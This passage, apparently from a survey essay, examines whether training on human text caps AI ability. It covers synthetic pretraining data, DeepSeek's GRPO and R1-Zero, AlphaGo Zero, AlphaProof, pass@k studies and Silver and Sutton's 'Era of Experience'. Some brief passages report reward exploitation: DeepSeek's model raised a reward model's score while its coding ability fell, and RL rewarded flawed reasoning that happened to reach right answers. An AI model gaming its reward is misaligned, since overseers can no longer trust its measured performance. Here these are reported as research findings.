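Most ordinary writing has no automatic checker, so researchers have to test whether model-written text helps in pretraining by experiment. In the most thorough study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. A model with 7 billion weights produced the synthetic text by rephrasing web pages, as clear prose or as questions and answers, and by writing new textbook chapters on topics taken from the web.

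| Training text | Compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| One-third rephrased pages, two-thirds web text | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster in longer training runs |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web text | Worse |

The best share of rephrased text was about 30% in most settings. These results contradict the strictest claims about collapse, according to which even 1% of synthetic text does harm. They also show that the kind of synthetic text matters, since training on the generated textbooks caused some of the damage that research on collapse had predicted. Rephrased text takes its facts from a page that a person wrote, while a new textbook chapter relies much more on the generating model for its facts.

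Much of the speed-up may come from the choice of baseline. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text, and they liken rephrasing text into clear prose to filtering it aggressively. Leading developers already filter their text heavily, so they would probably gain less. The researchers also judged models mainly by how well they predicted human writing, which may miss improvements in reasoning. Microsoft's Phi models rely on textbook-style data to improve reasoning. Their developers report that this data helps most when adding more web text no longer helps much, but that it somewhat reduces factual accuracy.

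Two of the findings count against the hope that models can simply write better and better training text for their successors. Larger models tolerated a high share of synthetic text less well than smaller ones did. And among generators used without a checker, one with 8 billion weights wrote better training text than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion did no better than the 8-billion model and was sometimes worse.

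All of this concerns a single round of training on models far smaller than the leading ones. Developers have gone further. Meta trained Llama 4 on synthetic reasoning data in a separate stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and *It's All Training* (2026) proposes using synthetic data from start to finish. Such a recipe still depends indirectly on human text if the model that writes the data learned from it. According to Transformer, synthetic text can complement human text, but nobody yet knows whether it can replace human text entirely.

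## 2024–2025: Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Feng and colleagues used a checker to choose which of a model's answers the next model should copy. In 2024, developers began to build such checkers into large-scale reinforcement learning. This became the main response to the imitation-ceiling objection because the score depends on whether an answer solves the problem, not on whether it matches a human example. In pretraining, a proof that improves on the textbook's by being shorter counts as an error because it differs from the textbook's text. A proof checker accepts both proofs, and a rule that favours short proofs would score the shorter one higher.

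In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek argued that the performance of models trained to replicate human reasoning is "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars". It trained its experimental model R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without the usual fine-tuning on written solutions.

DeepSeek scored R1-Zero on mathematics questions by comparing its final answers with known ones. The model could reach those answers by methods no person would use, or more reliably than people do, but it could not earn a reward for an answer nobody knew. Rewarding results that people have not yet achieved requires a check that works without a known answer, such as timing a program or verifying a proof by computer.

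### How one training step works

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does the following for each question:

1. The model writes a group of answers at a temperature of 1, so that they differ. R1-Zero wrote 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For programming problems, it runs tests. (R1-Zero also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required format.)
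3. The program computes each answer's advantage, which compares its reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

4. Training adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. For a right answer, the adjustment is much like the one pretraining would make if that answer were in the training text, so the model learns to imitate only its own correct answers.

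A second example shows why the model stops following human habits. Suppose that in seven-eighths of its answers to a type of problem, the model uses the method people usually write down, which works 20% of the time. In the other eighth, it uses an unusual method that works 60% of the time. Overall, it is again right 25% of the time. The average advantage is (0.2 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.12 for the usual method and (0.6 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +0.81 for the unusual one, so training shifts the model towards the unusual one. Next-token prediction would have kept each method as common as it is in human writing. For tasks with a reliable check, this weakens the output version of the objection.

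The full objective adds two brakes:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big].$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip limits how much the model can change in response to one batch. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, there is nothing more to gain once a right answer has become 20% more likely. The last term penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy. Keeping the base model as the reference would have kept R1-Zero close to human text, but DeepSeek set $\beta$ to only 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. *AgentMath* (2025), a later system, dropped the penalty altogether to encourage exploration.

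Dividing by the standard deviation also makes advantages larger when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, which the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a bias. A single right answer among 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect on the model.

### When every answer is wrong

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. *AgentMath*'s version adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the question.

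The base model must therefore succeed sometimes. If it solves a question with probability $p$, the chance of at least one right answer among 16 is $1-(1-p)^{16}$, which is 15% for $p$ = 1% and 1.6% for $p$ = 0.1%. R1-Zero's run had 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million in total. If its chance on every question had stayed at one in a million, about five answers would have been right.

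Those first successes come from pretraining. DeepSeek trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, a large share of them mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* says this text enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore depended heavily on human text in pretraining, although it needed no human demonstrations in its final stage.

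DeepSeek also tried base models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights. They never improved much on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32 billion weights or more did improve. Size isn't the only factor, because a 7-billion-weight model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after such training, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary fine-tuned version.

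The *DAPO* (2025) project raised a 32-billion-weight base model's score on the same exam from near 0% to 50%. This is consistent with the need for early successes, since a model that fails almost every question on a hard exam can still solve easier ones in training. Researchers disagree about whether the method adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

### o1 and R1-Zero

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, September 2024) showed the first large gain. It introduced o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The earlier GPT-4o had solved 12% of the problems on AIME 2024 (the appendix gives 9.3%). o1 solved 74%, or 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. Accuracy rose smoothly as reinforcement learning used more computation, but the chart's computation scale was logarithmic, so steady gains required multiplying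 the computation.

OpenAI described its method only in general terms, but DeepSeek published its own in January 2025. DeepSeek's paper reports that R1-Zero's score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, though the paper's first version gave the final score as 71.0%, the figure in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). A December 2024 version of o1 had already reached 79.2%, above both o1's first score and R1-Zero's. R1, the more polished model that DeepSeek released with R1-Zero, reached 79.8%.

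DeepSeek removed training text that overlapped with its tests but could not rule out that paraphrases remained. AIME 2025 was a better test because it took place after R1's training. R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems, well above the human participants' average of 6.2 but far from the limits of human mathematics.

R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer during training, and words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent, although DeepSeek had not given it any examples of checking one's work. "Wait" was almost absent at first and surged after step 8,000. These changes bear on nostalgebraist's earlier view that a text predictor lacks a critic, and on LeCun's formula, which assumes that it never recovers from an error. An answer that recovers from a mistake gets the same reward as one that was right throughout, so this training favours recovery,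 unlike training to copy finished solutions. Word counts don't measure how many of the corrections worked, but accuracy rose over the same period.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek began training with a few thousand examples in a conversational style and added a reward for keeping to one language. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the language reward slightly lowered coding scores. R1 did better than R1-Zero on most tests but worse on a Chinese mathematics contest, where it scored 78.8% and R1-Zero scored 88.1%. These results are some evidence that making a model reason in a humanlike way can reduce accuracy, though R1's training also differed in other ways.

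### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

DeepMind had dealt with the same objection in Go. It first trained AlphaGo to imitate human moves, using 100,000 games by top amateurs according to Quanta Magazine (2017), then improved it by having it play against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warned in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that human examples "may impose a ceiling", and they trained their new program, AlphaGo Zero, without any.

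Its neural network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a prediction of the result, $v$. A search then uses the network to explore how the game might continue, and returns improved probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The program plays both sides in this way until the rules give a result, $z$. Training then lowers

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

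where the last term keeps the network's weights, $\theta$, small. The middle term is the loss from next-token prediction, with moves instead of tokens. Only the target is different, because the network learns to predict the choices of its own search, which are usually better than its first guesses. A better network then improves the search. The ceiling in imitation therefore comes from a teacher that stays the same, and the loss function alone doesn't create one.

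Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training.

People often cite AlphaGo Zero's record against the objection, but language models are more like the AlphaGo versions that first trained on human games.

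| Program | Human games in training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | 5,185 |

A gap of 200 points means the stronger player should win about 75% of games. Master used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but also had human data and hand-designed inputs. It lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11, so the human material may have held it back, but it was already far stronger than the best human players. These programs started from imitation and still passed human level once they had another source of reward.

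AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), starting from random play with only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, and that the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. Each game had its own separately trained network. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well, so superhuman skill in one game did not carry over to another.

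The analogy with language models relies on several features of board games. The rules define every legal move and its effect, so a program can look ahead without trying anything in the real world. Each game ends with a result that a computer can determine. Every game starts from the same position, and self-play always supplies an opponent of about the right strength. In Go, even two players who move at random produce a winner, so a program can learn from its first games. A language model's attempts at a mathematics problem can all fail, which would leave it no success to learn from.

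DeepSeek tried using a search modelled on AlphaGo's in training but abandoned it, because there are vastly more ways to continue a text than a chess game and the researchers could not train a network to judge unfinished answers well enough. R1-Zero kept only one part of AlphaGo's approach, the use of problems with checkable results, which GRPO needs.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify them. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. Lean rejects invalid tactics and computes the result of valid ones, much as the rules of chess determine the position after a move. Lean can also accept a proof that no person has found.

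AlphaProof started from imitation rather than random play. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues first trained its 3-billion-weight network to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs (*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025).

The main stage required many more problems than people had written in Lean, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million formal statements. Some of the translations were wrong, but mistranslated statements that were false were still useful exercises because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them.

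For each statement, AlphaProof searched for a sequence of tactics, while its network suggested tactics and estimated how many more were needed. Each tactic carried a one-point penalty to encourage short proofs. Every verified proof then made the model better at solving harder problems, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

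When AlphaProof could not solve a problem, it had no successes to learn from, so it generated easier or more general variants and trained on those, sometimes for days. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved 43.7% with 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's AI chips (TPUs), and 58.3% with 500 chip-days of training on variants per problem. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which handled geometry, together reached a silver-medal score at the 2024 Olympiad.

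Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement means what its author intended. Experts translated the 2024 Olympiad problems into formal statements by hand. Lean also doesn't check whether a new concept is worth defining. Hubert and colleagues write that research mathematics requires building new theories as well as solving problems, and that how to give AI a sense of what is interesting remains an open question.

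### When people supply the score

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they will prefer. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. As Bowman noted, this can take a model beyond what the raters could write themselves. But if the raters can't tell a correct proof from a convincing false one, training on their ratings can't make the model prefer the correct one.

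Training can also exploit the reward model's mistakes. DeepSeek used one to make R1 more helpful and, in an experiment documented in *DeepSeek-R1*, saw the predicted score rise while performance on programming problems fell. It therefore limited preference rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. (For the helpfulness comparisons, DeepSeek had another of its models stand in for the human raters.)

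Rule-based checks are harder to exploit but cover fewer tasks. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's reinforcement learning because it had no reliable way to grade them, and it also lacked a reliable automatic score for creative writing. OpenAI's human evaluators strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

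### Computation and the cost of checking

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 512 processors about 198 hours. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000, without the much earlier work of pretraining the base model. AlphaProof's main stage used about 80,000 chip-days, or 1.9 million chip-hours, roughly 19 times R1-Zero's 101,000. (The chips differ, so this is only a rough comparison.)

More computation doesn't help much if checking is slow. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. R1 solved 49.2% of a set of real software problems, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. This gain was far smaller than the one on AIME.

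David Silver, who helped create AlphaGo and AlphaProof, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want to train models on more than problems a computer can mark. According to Crouse's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (2025), they date a new "Era of Experience" from AlphaProof and suggest rewards such as exam results, energy use or profit. Such rewards would cover much more of what people do, but a company's profit may take months to measure and depends on many things besides the model's decisions.

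## 2025–2026: Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only draws it out

R1-Zero could learn only from problems that its base model already solved sometimes. In April 2025, researchers at Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities revived the imitation-ceiling objection by asking whether reinforcement learning (RL) adds any ability to the base model. If RL only makes a model give more often the answers its base model could already give, then any limit the base model got from learning on human text remains.

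Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. When k is 1, this is ordinary accuracy. A model with a high pass@256 solves most of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, even if a single attempt rarely succeeds.

### Base models catch up

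The study compared RL-trained models released by other groups with the models they started from. For mathematics, it used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on six problem sets ranging from school exercises to AIME. It also tested two pairs of models on programming and one pair on problems with pictures. On the hardest sets, each model got 1,024 attempts per problem.

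The RL-trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

The researchers also trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model themselves, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems. Its scores on those same problems moved in opposite directions.

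| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On similar problems that the model had not trained on, pass@256 fell further, from 69.1% to 63.9%. But on the easier MATH500 set, all six RL algorithms compared left pass@256 slightly above the base model's 96.2%.

Accuracy can rise while pass@256 falls because a model that solves a problem with probability $p$ has a chance of $1-(1-p)^k$ of solving it within $k$ attempts. With 256 attempts, a 2% success rate is nearly as good as an 80% one. Suppose that a test has only two problems:

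| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 20% | 80% |
| Success rate on problem B | 2% | 0.01% |
| Average pass@1 | 11% | 40% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 51% |

The base model is ahead from the ninth attempt on. Training can make the model worse at problem B because the same weights handle both problems. Pushing the model towards the method that works on A may make it less likely to try the one that solves B.

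In these comparisons, the RL-trained models solved few problems that the models they started from had not. On AIME 2024, one 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, and the model it started from solved all but one of those. Yue and colleagues also found that a base model assigned fairly high probability to the solutions its RL-trained version wrote, but they checked this on only two problems.

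They concluded that RL, as developers then used it, had not taught the models new ways to reason. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did raise pass@k at every number of attempts.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one, and a high pass@1024 may not mean much. Yue and colleagues therefore checked some of the solutions by hand. The base model had reached the right answer on 25 of the hardest school-level problems, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one sound argument. It had done the same for five out of six hard AIME problems. Those samples are small, but the base models also caught up in programming, where guessing rarely works because a program has to pass a set of tests.

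Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a larger scale. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the model that the DAPO project trained from it, and counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. A smaller model from DeepSeek graded the reasoning in each attempt several times, and the researchers checked some of its grades on the hardest problems by hand.

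The base model caught up again by the usual measure, but the RL-trained model stayed well ahead by the stricter one on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. AIME 2025 is the better evidence because it took place after the base model's training. The two models differed little on two easier sets, which the base model could already solve in a few attempts, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

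Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of attempts with a correct argument, $\alpha$ the chance that a correct argument leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for a faulty argument. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantage of each kind of attempt is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{(correct)}, \qquad \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{(faulty)}.$$

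If 30% of the arguments are correct, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.2, these come to about +1.0 and −0.43, so training favours correct arguments. But it also rewards every faulty argument that happens to end in the right answer. When the researchers repeated the DAPO training, many right answers to the easier training questions still came with flawed reasoning after 180 training steps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that if the base model is poor enough, training can settle on a bad method that sometimes works and never find the good one.

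This reply weakens the finding for hard mathematics, though it covers only one pair of models and relies on a fallible judge. The judge had learned from a reasoning model, so its verdicts might be biased toward arguments written in that model's style. The reply also doesn't explain the programming results.

### Longer training on more kinds of problem

Another reply was that the RL runs had been too short and too narrow. NVIDIA's ProRL project (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for longer and on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles that it had been bad at. NVIDIA reported that pass@k then rose on some of the puzzles, even at large k.

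In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) retested the ProRL model with far more attempts. They also accepted correct answers from the starting model that were in the wrong format, since ProRL had learned the expected format in training.

| Puzzle | First attempt, before and after ProRL | Many attempts, before and after ProRL |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring a 20-point graph | 0%, 88% | 90%, 100% (4,096 attempts) |
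| Dice probabilities | 0%, 18% | 100%, 100% (8,192 attempts) |
| Boxnet, a planning puzzle | 2%, 10% | 35%, 49% (16,384 attempts) |
| Family relationships | 14%, 84% | 100%, 88% (1,024 attempts) |

Whether RL counts as adding the ability to solve graph colouring puzzles depends on how many attempts the tester allows. With 256 attempts, the starting model solves 29% of the puzzles and the ProRL model solves all of them, but with 4,096 attempts the starting model reaches 90%. Boxnet is better evidence that RL adds ability, since the starting model was still 14 points behind after 16,384 attempts.

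On standard tests of mathematics, science, programming and factual knowledge, ProRL solved 36 questions that its starting model had not, but failed 163 that the starting model had solved. Losses outnumbered gains in every model Wu and colleagues tested, from 1 to 14 billion parameters. In the two largest, however, the losses were only about 1% of the questions their starting models had solved.

### Rare answers and impossible ones

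Wu and colleagues also prove that RL can't train a model to produce an answer to which the base model gives zero probability, because the model learns only from answers it generates and will never generate that one.

For real language models, the theorem has almost no direct consequences. They give every token at least a tiny probability, so no answer is strictly impossible, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. What matters is whether training can do anything with an answer that is merely very unlikely. In an idealised version of RL, correct answers that start with a total probability of $c$ end up with

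$$\frac{e^{\beta}c}{1-c+e^{\beta}c},$$

where $\beta$ now stands for the weight of the reward against staying close to the base model. If $c$ is one in a million, a $\beta$ of 13.8 raises the success rate to 50%. Under this formula pass@k can never fall, so the losses in the experiments must come from things it leaves out, such as limited sampling and weights that serve many problems at once.

It also leaves out that the model must first find a correct answer. If a model works alone on a problem it would solve once in a million attempts, and gets no credit for partial success, that tiny probability is in practice almost as bad as zero.

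Learning the steps separately can let a model find solutions that it would almost never find by sampling from the base model. Suppose a solution takes five steps and the model gets each one right 1% of the time. It will find the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If the model is rewarded for each step separately on easier problems, and training raises its success rate on each to 90%, it will find the whole solution 59% of the time. At each stage the model samples from its latest version rather than the base model, so the range of answers it can reach changes as training continues.

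Wu and colleagues have a second theorem, for training that has to stay close to the base model, but its bound is loose. Even if the trained model differs from the base model by a KL divergence of only 0.01, the bound allows an answer that had negligible probability under the base model to reach 14%. R1-Zero could also move much further from its base model, because DeepSeek kept replacing the reference model.

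It is also hard to tell by testing whether a model cannot solve a problem or only rarely does. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, the success rate could still be as high as one in 2,700, at 95% confidence.

### Problems the starting model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built a task that no model could have seen before. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots, into a small programming language and wrote new puzzles for it. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept only robots whose coloured tape contains a certain sequence. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights, failed all 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, or 12,800 attempts in total, which puts its average success rate below about one in 4,000.

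Training with pass-or-fail rewards produced no improvement because every attempt scored zero. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This alone did not produce full solutions, but it gave the model a starting point. When they switched back to pass-or-fail rewards, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply. By the end, the model solved every test puzzle.

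This is the clearest case of RL teaching a model something it could not previously do in any practical sense. Nobody showed it a solution, although people did design the partial credit. But scores on a harder family of puzzles stayed at zero even with partial credit. Practice on similar puzzles, about colour patterns, could replace the partial credit, but practice on equally hard number puzzles could not.

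Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Afterwards it solved 60–70% of problems for some new combinations of skills it had practised separately, but almost none that required a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) tested mathematics and found that models usually failed even to combine two practised skills. Their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

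Results on combining skills vary with the task and with what the model has seen.

- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than in training and arrange the calculation in ways they had not practised.
- In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended a model's skill from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts. It did so only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without them RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part.
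- *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on two-part problems raised a 30-billion-weight model's accuracy on three-part problems from 58% to 78%.

The discovery version of the objection allows for recombination and denies anything beyond it, so it fits these small models quite well.

### Help from a teacher, tools and larger models

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed the problems on which every attempt fails. They gave five models with 7 or 8 billion weights 256 attempts at each training problem to find the problems at the edge of their ability. A teacher model then wrote solutions to about 20 of these, and the models trained on the solutions before RL. After three rounds, average pass@256 on mathematics tests had risen by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain does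 not come from RL alone, but RL needed very few worked solutions to achieve it.

Yue and colleagues had suggested that models might learn more by interacting with an environment over several steps. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested this with models that could run searches. The RL-trained model solved 81% of one category of tool-use tasks within 64 attempts, compared with 77% for the base model and 73% for a model trained on examples. In mathematics, which was not part of the training, it solved three problems that the base model had not, but failed three that the base model had solved.

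*KARL* (2026) used RL to train a considerably larger model, the 106-billion-weight GLM 4.5 Air, to search for information. The trained model did better with two attempts than the original did with sixteen, and it solved some problems that the original had failed sixteen times. *KARL* presents this as direct evidence of new ability. But sixteen failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 17%, so the original model may already have been able to solve many of those problems.

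The evidence has therefore shifted somewhat towards the view that RL adds ability since April 2025, mostly because training methods have improved. Much less is known about the effect of scale. Wen and colleagues note that most studies use models with no more than 32 billion weights because RL training is so expensive, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more of it would put RL-trained models ahead of their base models.

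### Why the base model's range is not a human limit

Even if Yue and colleagues are right and RL never lets a model solve a problem its base model couldn't, a human-level limit would follow only if base models couldn't solve problems beyond human ability. None of these experiments tests that. They compare models with other models, mostly on problems that people have already solved, and don't measure how people would do with 256 attempts.

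Human level usually means what someone can do reliably. A model that colours a graph correctly once in thousands of attempts is worse at it than a careful person, while one that succeeds 88% of the time on the first attempt may well be better. RL can therefore take a model past people without adding to the list of things it can do at all. Where a computer can check the results, even rare successes are useful, because a developer can run the model thousands of times and keep what passes. A base model's list might then already include things that no person has done. Models trained with RL at a far larger scale than in these experiments have proved theorems that nobody had proved before.

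The base model can also change. Distillation widened the range of problems a model could solve, so developers can train a new model on the RL-trained model's best solutions and run RL again. An answer that was one in a million may then be common enough to learn from. AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way, by learning from its own search. The losses that Yue, Wu and their colleagues measured are a problem for this loop, because later rounds can't build on a rare method that disappeared in an earlier one.

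## 2025–2026: Researchers who keep the objection and change the training

Several of the best-known proponents of the imitation-ceiling objection still expect AI to surpass humans. They see the objection as a reason to train AI differently, and three of them have founded companies to do so. They disagree about what is wrong with imitation, and therefore about whether it is useful to start with a model trained on human text.

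### Silver and Sutton's essay

Silver and Sutton wrote in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025) that imitating people, on its own, "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important subjects. They combine the supply and discovery versions of the objection. They argue that developers have used up most of the data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will, and that existing data can't contain new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs because these lie beyond what people know.

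These researchers think model-written text generated by a fixed procedure won't remove the limit, because a model that keeps improving will outgrow the procedure. They want training data that improve as the model does, and think such data can come only from the model's own attempts to do things.

Silver and Sutton extend the objection to human ratings. An expert who scores a cake recipe by reading it judges it before anyone has baked the cake. If the expert underrates an unusual recipe, the model learns to avoid it, and Silver and Sutton call the result an "impenetrable ceiling". A person who eats the cake and reports whether it was good gives what they call a grounded reward, because the report measures a consequence. The distinction is useful, but "impenetrable" is too strong, since ratings can still train a model to write better than the raters could.

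Silver and Sutton propose four changes. An agent should learn over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. It should act through computers and instruments as well as through text. Its rewards should come from measurements such as heart rate, exam results or the strength of a material. It should also be free to reason in ways that don't resemble human language. They illustrate the last point with the history of physics. An agent trained on human thinking from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on human thinking from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. They argue that people moved on from each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and that an agent would have to do the same.

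Someone still has to choose the rewards. The essay suggests a neural network that combines measurements according to what the user asks for. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the network. With $\theta$ for the network's weights, $r_\theta$ for the reward it computes and $U$ for the user's satisfaction, the idea amounts to

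$$\max_\theta\ U(\pi_\theta), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_\theta(t)\Big].$$

The agent's behaviour, $\pi_\theta$, is whatever earns the most reward, and the outer problem is to choose the reward whose results please the user. Human judgment guides that choice, but the agent does most of its learning without human judgment. If users can't tell a good result from one that only looks good, the outer problem has the same weakness as ordinary ratings.

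The essay acknowledges that its approach has a poor record outside games. RL agents mastered Go, StarCraft and poker but never progressed to open-ended problems with ill-defined rewards. Models trained on human data could handle such problems, and researchers largely dropped RL. The essay aims to combine the breadth of human data with RL's capacity for discovery. It also predicts that physical experience will be slow to gather, because processes such as drug trials take time.

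Important discoveries across many fields would count against the essay if they were made by a model trained only on human text and ratings, but not if they were made by one trained heavily with RL. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof and DeepSeek's work as signs that the change has begun, and most leading models now get a lot of RL training. The essay is therefore compatible with nearly anything today's models might do, except level off.

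### Sutton and Patel on where to start

Sutton goes further on his own. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him why developers shouldn't start with a language model and then teach it from experience. Patel suggested that training on text would give the model reasonable first guesses, so it would get some answers right and have something to learn from.

Sutton rejected the premise that imitation gives a model a first guess. He said a guess has to be about something, and a language model's training shows what a person said but does not define a right thing to say. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a learner can check what people told it against the reward it gets. He also said that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen in the world, and that they are not surprised and do not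 change when something unexpected happens. Patel objected that a model often notices halfway through a mathematics problem that its approach is wrong and starts again. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, and that the model does not predict what the world will do in response.

Patel then brought up the gold medals that language models had won at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton granted that a model can have a goal in mathematics, which is to find the proof. But he thought mathematics was closer to planning, where the consequences follow from the assumptions, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. LeCun makes nearly the same exception.

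His remaining argument is historical. Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* and concluded that general methods that exploit more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge, in areas including chess, Go and speech recognition. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but has always turned out badly in practice. He guessed that researchers get attached to it. He also said that language models are an awkward case because they use enormous amounts of both computation and human knowledge.

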